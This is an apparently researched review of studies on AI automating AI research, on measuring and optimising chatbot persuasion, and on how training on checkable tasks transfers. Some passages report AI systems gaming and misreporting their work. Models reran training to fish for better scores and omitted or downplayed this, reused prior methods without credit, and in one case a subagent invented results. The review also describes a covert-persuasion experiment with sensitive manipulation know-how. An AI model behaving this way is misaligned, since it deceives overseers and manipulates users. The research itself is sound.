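Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested newer models with much larger budgets. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which compares an agent's invention with a human one the model has never seen. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and were asked to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

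Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably and seemed to copy earlier methods that Sol had access to. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method. The full report (Owen, 2026) gives 2% for Fable 5, whose method was essentially useless.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs when they stopped making progress and keeping the better scores, much like the agents that picked lucky seeds. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns at all. Both models described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work those methods were based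 on.

A reader with only the write-ups could have accepted either method as a real advance. Epoch AI checked the training runs and the models' recorded reasoning and found that neither method was one. Owen and Bye point out that this checking reduces the value of using AI for research. An LLM judge that reads only the final paper would also lack the evidence from the runs and the recorded reasoning.

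Models that knew about SDPO did better but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Since the method works, the implementation was presumably faulty or the tests were too weak.

SDPO is a demanding standard because human researchers try many training methods, and this one succeeded well enough to publish. A typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of it. InnovationEval has so far used only this technique, and models are improving quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

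### Papers graded by the people who knew the question best

InnovationEval had a final number to compare, but much research does not produce one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore relied on expert judgement. In their "shadow evaluation", they gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, had it write its own paper on each, and asked researchers who had written the originals to grade the results. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

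Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each of two research questions, with full internet access, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs. The first question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model is used to, in models that make predictions from tables. The target was a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

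The agents handled all the engineering except one bug in the agent software. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators. Nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The experts nevertheless rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent concluded no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

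Both experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when the agents tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and quickly dropped them. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had over 100 hours left.

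Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the design, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and gradual neglect of instructions. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which the instructions had specified.

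### When the reviewer objects and the author carries on

A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts without seeing the work behind it. It reviewed the personas paper four times and the other paper ten times, and never gave a score above 4 out of 10. It raised many of the experts' main objections but buried them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

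The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside reviewing tool, recommended accepting all four drafts it received. Both agents gave these recommendations too much weight and cited them in their final reports. A system that kept revising until any one reviewer recommended acceptance would have stopped with a paper that the experts rejected.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. If so, developers could use a model's reviews as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so the stricter reviewer would have looked just as accurate if it had rejected every paper it saw. Its false accept rate was zero on these drafts, but its rate of accepting good papers is unknown. Measuring that rate would require good papers on the same questions, such as those by the original authors.

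### How much two rejections show

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents can do publishable research. Before the runs, the median forecast among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. The very low grades are stronger evidence than the count of rejections, because neither paper came close to acceptance.

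The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design. The agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Still, a grader with no stake in the question would probably also have noticed the unreadable prose and the conclusions that went far beyond the data.

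Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the pattern on the question about tables. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its chosen method or write the paper. It improved on the first agent by using a real dataset instead of artificial ones. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

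Blind peer review would avoid the graders' possible bias but has a large error rate. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the acceptances. If reviewers accepted a weak paper one time in ten, ten such papers would have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, so the number of submissions matters. The developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes whole papers, disclosed that they had submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

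The results of a larger study agree with those of the two shadow evaluations. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) describes an assessment of 135 AI-written papers from nine agents. The researchers found integrity defects in 114, and none of the 135 met all the criteria set by scientists. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt to deceive in their agents' logs. In five cases a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent caught the problem each time. The research was still not good despite the honest reporting, so an integrity check cannot replace a judgement of quality.

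### A model that judges the next step

Expert grading takes days per paper. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes a faster test of research judgement that looks at single decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude in which the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

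Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The difference is about twice its standard error, assuming the two results are independent samples, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when a person had made a poor choice. Anthropic says this rules out a like-for-like comparison. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would win half of all comparisons only if poor human choices made up 68% of the moments.

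The 20% figure also shows that the judge did not always prefer Claude's suggestions, but it does not rule out a smaller bias. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but had to imagine where the model's step would have led because nobody had carried it out. A suggestion that sounds sensible can fail for reasons that appear only when someone tries it. The test is therefore more useful for comparing models with each other than with people. A stronger version would run both steps.

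### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

The studies with a fixed score offer some evidence of how well people and models can judge an idea before trying it. In early versions of the weak-to-strong project, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. The results were much worse than when agents developed ideas as they went. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and the agents wasted computation on them that they would have used elsewhere if they had been adapting to early results.

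Experienced researchers had similar trouble. Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers for 30 ideas on seven of the ten bad behaviours and had each idea implemented. For three of the seven, no idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The scoring was harsh, since an idea got zero if even one benchmark failed to improve, and good researchers normally revise an idea after its first test. But the specialists had chosen these ideas themselves, so their confidence was a poor guide to the first result.

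A poor starting idea did little harm when the agents could test many others. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups performed about equally well. An LLM judge is unlikely to be a good substitute for such tests. Garikaparthi and colleagues cite work by Si and others showing that an LLM judge's ratings correlate poorly with the results when someone carries out the research.

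The shadow evaluations also show that the test itself can be a poor verifier. The agents rejected promising ideas after experiments too small to be conclusive. False rejections mostly slow a large search, but they can eliminate every good idea when an agent has only a handful. Suppose an agent has six ideas, each with a 20% chance of being good. With perfect tests, it keeps at least one good idea 74% of the time. If its tests wrongly reject half of the good ideas, that falls to 47%.

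None of these studies tested the closest equivalent of best-of-N in mathematics, in which agents would write many complete papers on one question and a judge would choose among them. The shadow evaluations suggest that each paper would cost up to a few thousand dollars, not including expert review.

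## Persuasion measured by its effect on people

Persuasion is open-ended, but researchers can measure its outcome. They ask people for their opinion before and after they talk to a chatbot, then compare the change with that of people who talked about something else. The difference is the average change that the argument caused, and no expert has to judge whether the argument was good.

Measuring persuasion this way is slow and expensive, because opinions also change for other reasons. The standard errors reported in the largest set of experiments so far imply that, among people with the same starting opinion, final opinions had a standard deviation of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. At that level of variation, an experiment needs about 4,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two versions of a chatbot. A system that has seconds to choose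 among 20 drafts of a reply can't run such an experiment, so it needs a substitute for the listener, such as a reward model trained on past conversations or a language model that simulates the listener.

### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested the first kind of stand-in on real people. Their three experiments covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Most participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points.

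The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so one conversation gave several training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would mark the latest reply as compelling, and how the participant would later rate the conversation.

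The second and third experiments used best-of-N sampling. A model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies to each message, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply.

The training data give a weak signal for choosing among candidate replies. Each conversation provides only one measured change of opinion, which depends heavily on the person. A reward model that has mainly learned who is easy to persuade would be little help, because all the candidates at a given turn are for the same person and would get similar scores.

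### How much selection added

This is a rare direct test of best-of-N in open-ended work, because the final measurement came from the people the system was trying to persuade. The researchers randomly chose which conversations used selection. The table gives each model's persuasive effect in points, from Hackenburg and colleagues' supplementary results.

| Model | Candidates per reply | Without selection | With selection | Difference |
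|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

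Selection added an average of 2.3 points (about a third) to the 7.3-point effect of the two Llama models, which the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation themselves. It added 0.6 points (about 6%) to the 9.8-point effect of the models that companies had already trained extensively. The abstract's figure of "as much as 51%" matches the gain for the smallest model in the table.

A learned judge can therefore improve open-ended work, even when the improvement is measured without relying on any judge's opinion. The gain for the stronger models is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.1 points. It comes entirely from the third experiment. The second found no gain for these models, but it had less than a quarter as many participants for this comparison and could easily have missed one.

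Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less variation to select from. If the persuasiveness of candidate replies has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the reward model's scores, and both are normally distributed, then choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies increases persuasiveness by an average of 1.63ρσ over choosing one at random. When a model's replies are all alike, σ is small, so even an accurate reward model adds little.

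The same calculation gives 1.87ρσ for 20 candidates and 3.24ρσ for 1,000, so a search 50 times as large as the third experiment's would gain less than twice as much. Even that gain assumes the scores stay equally informative at the top of their range. The experiments can't confirm this, because none of them compared different numbers of candidates. They also provide no evidence about over-optimisation, which might appear only in larger searches.

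The reward model was also limited because all the candidates in each conversation followed the same instructions about how to persuade, so it could choose between wordings but not strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues think choosing between strategies would probably work better.

With selection, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. That may be true eventually, but the judge in their own system was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, which took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants to train.

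### Larger models, other training and better instructions

The experiments also measured several other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Selection by the reward model, Llama models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the original training | 1.6 |
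| Selection by the reward model, company-trained models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |

The figure for computation comes from a line fitted across 17 models. The trend among the company-trained models alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, probably because their other training differed so much. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size.

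The result for instructions came from a small search with people as the verifier. Each conversation used one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Instructions to use facts and evidence did best overall, although a debating style did slightly better in the first set of conversations. Two methods supported by earlier research on persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values and first drawing out the listener's views, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

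For strong models, choosing the right strategy mattered more than choosing the best reply. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 had an effect of 15.5 points with the information strategy and 10.5 with the others. This difference was four times its gain from selecting among replies. Testing eight strategies on people is feasible because the best one can be reused in every later conversation, while a reply is useful only once.

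Developers can choose a model in the same way. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much someone could persuade people by combining the best settings. They used part of the data to predict which combinations of model, instructions, training and personal information would work best, then measured the effect of those combinations in conversations not used for the prediction. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the position, it was about 26 points.

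### AI against debaters and canvassers

Newer models have since beaten skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared six models with several groups of people across 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 participants did not know whether their partner was human.

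| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In a follow-up, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a statistically clear improvement, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

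In a final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The published methods describe ordinary models with written instructions and no selection among candidate replies, so search does not explain these results.

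Selection did play a part before the experiments began. The researchers used the information strategy because it had performed best in the 2025 experiments. For the donations, they used their most persuasive model and a strategy that had worked in an earlier study. The system therefore benefited from a search that used the measured behaviour of thousands of people as its verifier.

The researchers also searched for persuasive people through a tournament. It began with 1,154 online workers, who held 9,475 conversations over four rounds, and those with the largest estimated effects advanced. The 87 winners who took part in the main experiment were 2.5 points more persuasive than ordinary workers. Extra practice and higher pay may explain some of that gain, but the result suggests that selecting by real outcomes works even with only about eight conversations per competitor.

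### Eight weeks of covert argument

These experiments paid people to discuss a political question, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

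The open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 0.034. The shifts in votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month were 21 percentage points and 1 point, respectively. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. The more sensitive measure, based on three questions, gives slightly better evidence of a small effect.

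One reason for the difference is that the assistant rarely made the covert argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among the people it reached, the covert argument moved opinion by only 0.068 standard deviations.

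The team tested the covert instructions extensively in advance and chose models partly for their ability to find openings to mention basic income. During the experiment, the assistant also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a verifier to judge whether each mention was natural or forced, and the system deleted a closing paragraph if the mention in it seemed forced. This check made the argument less conspicuous but not more persuasive.

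Better selection of replies would probably have made little difference, since a reward model can improve what a chatbot says about a subject but can't make people raise it. If selection had strengthened the covert argument by a third, as it did for the Llama models, the effect would have risen from 0.034 to about 0.045 standard deviations, still only an eighth of the effect of the open conversation.

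Persuasion also depends on the topic. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which a six-minute chat moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, much less than the typical effect on policy opinions in the UK experiments.

### Simulated listeners

Using a language model as the listener would cost much less than using a panel of people. The model could rate every candidate reply by how much its stated opinion changed in response. To find out whether these ratings are useful, researchers would have to test whether higher-rated replies also change more real people's minds, especially among the highest-rated replies.

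The experiments described so far did not test a full simulated listener, but they give some reasons for caution. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real outcomes and still added little for strong models. A simulated listener without such training might rely on what people have written about persuasion, and two methods favoured in that literature did worse than using no strategy.

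Ordinary reward models, which predict which reply a user will like, may even score less persuasive replies higher. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations and generated new replies under the instructions for open persuasion. A widely available reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones. Those users had asked about something else, so they would naturally prefer a reply without a long political argument. But a system that chose replies by this score would have favoured the covert approach, which persuaded people far less.

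Velez and colleagues also used a simulation to predict how often the covert argument would come up. They replayed each person's earlier conversations with the covert instructions switched on and counted the openings for the argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, so the simulation predicted exposure well. It did not predict who would change their mind, but the overall effect was so small that the experiment could hardly have detected such differences between people.

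If the goal is lasting persuasion, even a real person's answer just after a conversation is only a proxy. Five to ten months after the conversations in the 2026 study, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A reward model trained on immediate answers can't distinguish an argument with a lasting effect from one that people soon forget.

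### Persuasive and inaccurate

A verifier that is useful for persuading people can be useless for establishing the truth. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations in their study. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' scores. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower in several of the most persuasive conditions.

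The table compares the information strategy with the average of the other strategies in the third experiment.

| Model | Effect in points: information / others | Claims per conversation: information / others | Accurate claims: information / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.4 / 8.5 | 11 / 3 | 84% / 90% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 15.4 / 11.8 | 28 / 9 | 62% / 78% |
| GPT-4.5 | 15.5 / 10.5 | 22 / 8 | 72% / 82% |
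| Grok-3 | 11.8 / 9.0 | 35 / 13 | 45% / 73% |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate, even though the instructions asked for high-quality facts. Best-of-N selection by the reward model reduced accuracy much less. It lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models and had no clear effect on the others. The evidence that models become less accurate as they become more persuasive therefore comes mainly from the instructions and from the newer version of GPT-4o.

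Inaccuracy does not seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points and it became no more persuasive. Grok-3 made the most claims and the least accurate ones, yet it was less persuasive than GPT-4.5. More likely, having to produce many claims makes models more persuasive and also leads them to make more mistakes.

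Listeners did not correct for this. In the 2026 study, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Even a reward model that predicted those changes perfectly would therefore not favor true claims over false ones, so more precise predictions would not make the replies more accurate.

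A developer could add a second verifier that rejects replies with false claims before the reward model chooses among the rest. This might barely reduce persuasiveness, because false claims persuade no better than true ones. But a system that makes 28 claims over seven turns averages four per reply, so with 20 candidate replies it would have to check about 80 claims each turn. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect the accuracy of persuasive AI to depend mainly on the people who build and deploy it, since its audience is unlikely to notice errors.

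## Whether progress on checkable tasks spreads

Models could improve at open-ended work without a good verifier for it if the skills they learn on checkable tasks carry over. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, distinguishes this from developers finding ways to grade more kinds of work automatically. She expected some of both. She guessed in 2025 that automatic grading would reach a few more areas, and that models would then need only hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples to do very well in many others.

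Toner also points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Whether a reaction produces a certain chemical is a matter of fact, but finding out requires a laboratory. Writing a poem that follows strict rules has no single right answer, but it is easy to check whether the poem follows them.

### The verifier's law and the single curve

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the verifier's law and expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task suits training best when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A model then gets many informative updates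 during training. Wei predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others.

Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he observes that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Progress on hard-to-verify tasks would therefore rarely show up in benchmarks, even if it were happening.

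The philosopher Toby Ord expects tasks that are hard to check to gain less from this kind of training, and thinks they may level off at a lower standard. Anthropic took a different view in its June 2026 essay, writing that every capability it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve".

Anthropic's main figure for open-ended tasks comes from its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model scored a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The session record includes users' corrections, so the scoring didn't rely only on the model's own judgment, but it would probably miss a fault that the user noticed only a week later. Anthropic adds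 that changes in the mix of work can move the rate in the short term.

"Open-ended" also has a narrower meaning here than "unverifiable". In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible. Nobody had told it where to look, but everyone could see whether the jobs stopped crashing. Tasks like this are hard to specify but fairly easy to check, so rapid progress on them is compatible with Ord's expectation. In the same essay, Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. It allows that more computation and data might not produce such judgement, though it considers a general stall unlikely.

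Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was 90% confident of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His one "little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. Patel objected that people get good at both kinds of task, so the emphasis on verification suggested that Amodei didn't trust models to generalise well. Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to others. In his bad scenario, AI masters all verifiable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

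Amodei compares reinforcement learning to the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He expects reinforcement learning to improve in the same way as developers add more kinds of training task. This is a good argument for variety, but it does not fully cover tasks that lack an exact check. Next-word prediction can be checked as exactly for a poem as for a proof. Reinforcement learning has no such uniform check, so broadening it might still leave those tasks out.

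In a forum comment, Pfau separates the question of how well reinforcement learning generalises overall from whether there is an extra barrier between easily checked tasks and the rest. For example, solving olympiad problems is easy to check, while comparing the clarity of two proofs is a neighbouring task that is harder to check. Pfau guesses that training on a neighbouring task takes three to ten times as many examples as training on the target task itself. If so, developers could make up for a missing verifier with a larger budget, unless Ord is right about a lower ceiling on performance.

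### Training on one subject and testing on others

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, compared 18 released models with their versions before reinforcement learning. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which covers medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the areas they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in other areas. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, and lost 0.27 on the knowledge benchmarks.

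Individual models varied widely around the averages. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 in both. Eight of the 18 models got worse even at the tasks they were trained for. Their developers used different data and methods, so it is hard to tell how much of any change came from the choice of training subject.

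Hu and colleagues therefore trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model three separate times, each time on 40,000 problems from one of the three areas. Training on mathematics or programming improved the model in that area and made it significantly worse outside it. Mathematics training, for example, raised mathematics scores by 3.13 points and lowered scores outside mathematics by 1.81 points. It did improve programming, so the losses came from the knowledge benchmarks. A different training algorithm gave similar results. But when they started from a Llama model, mathematics training raised scores outside mathematics by 1.41 points, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

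The run on knowledge questions made the model better at mathematics and worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because subjects such as law and medicine have no common pattern of reasoning to learn. Because even direct training on knowledge questions did not help, the failure of mathematics training to help is weak evidence of a special barrier between mathematics and knowledge questions.

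Some scores may also reflect the format of the answers. One original model scored 3.26% on PubMedQA, whose medical questions are answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher, so the grader probably failed to recognise many of the answers. All 16 benchmarks also have answer keys or tests, so the study measured transfer between subjects, not from checkable work to work that nobody can check.

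Other studies of checkable tasks found more transfer. According to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning generalised well to other subjects, while models trained to imitate worked solutions did not. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra scores by 29.1% and geometry scores by 22.3%. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports useful transfer between mathematics and science but much less to logic and puzzles. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes transfer from office tasks to programming.

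### Why the same training helps one model and harms another

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) may explain some of these conflicts. The study trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

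Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps the strategies that earned the most reward on similar problems, in the same proportions as before, and drops the others. Suppose a model would use strategy A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50% on a new task. If training on mathematics rewards A and B equally and C less, the trained model uses A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. If only B works on the new task, the success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but if only C works, it falls from 50% to zero. The result therefore depends on which strategies the training rewarded, which ones work on the new task, and how often the model used each one before training. Differences in those starting proportions could explain why Qwen and Gemma had different results.

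The models' solutions provide some support for the theory. Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Of the trained Qwen model's answers, 12.7% used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the original model used 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time.

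A narrower choice of strategies also affects test-time search. Training most often raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered coverage with 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This helps a user who asks once but hurts a system that searches widely. Coverage can also rise on tasks where the original model rarely succeeds. On BoxNet, a planning task that was not in the training data, mathematics training raised the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage from 34% to 51%.

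*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes how transfer can fail even when a model succeeds in training. The model can learn to solve the training tasks with the intended strategy, then fall back on a brittle one when given harder problems from an unfamiliar area.

A model also needs some ability before training can improve it. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on problems about cause and effect. Each problem describes ten linked yes-or-no variables and asks for a probability. There are three types of question: what an observation implies, what would follow from setting a variable by hand, and what would have happened if one variable had been different. They trained on one type and tested on all three.

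Models with 7 or 32 billion parameters did better on new types of question when trained by reinforcement learning than when trained to give the answer directly. Models with 3 billion parameters did not. They tried to work through the calculation before training and nearly always got it wrong, and after reinforcement learning they skipped the working and guessed. Reinforcement learning did not help models of any size on the third type of question. None of the solutions the researchers read used a standard method for such problems, and hints in the prompt barely helped. The reward always came from an exact calculation, so the quality of the verifier cannot explain the failures.

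### From mathematics to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer to open-ended work. They trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. They then tested it on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and two sets of chat prompts (AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard). The chat score is how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to one from an older model.

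| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer key | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

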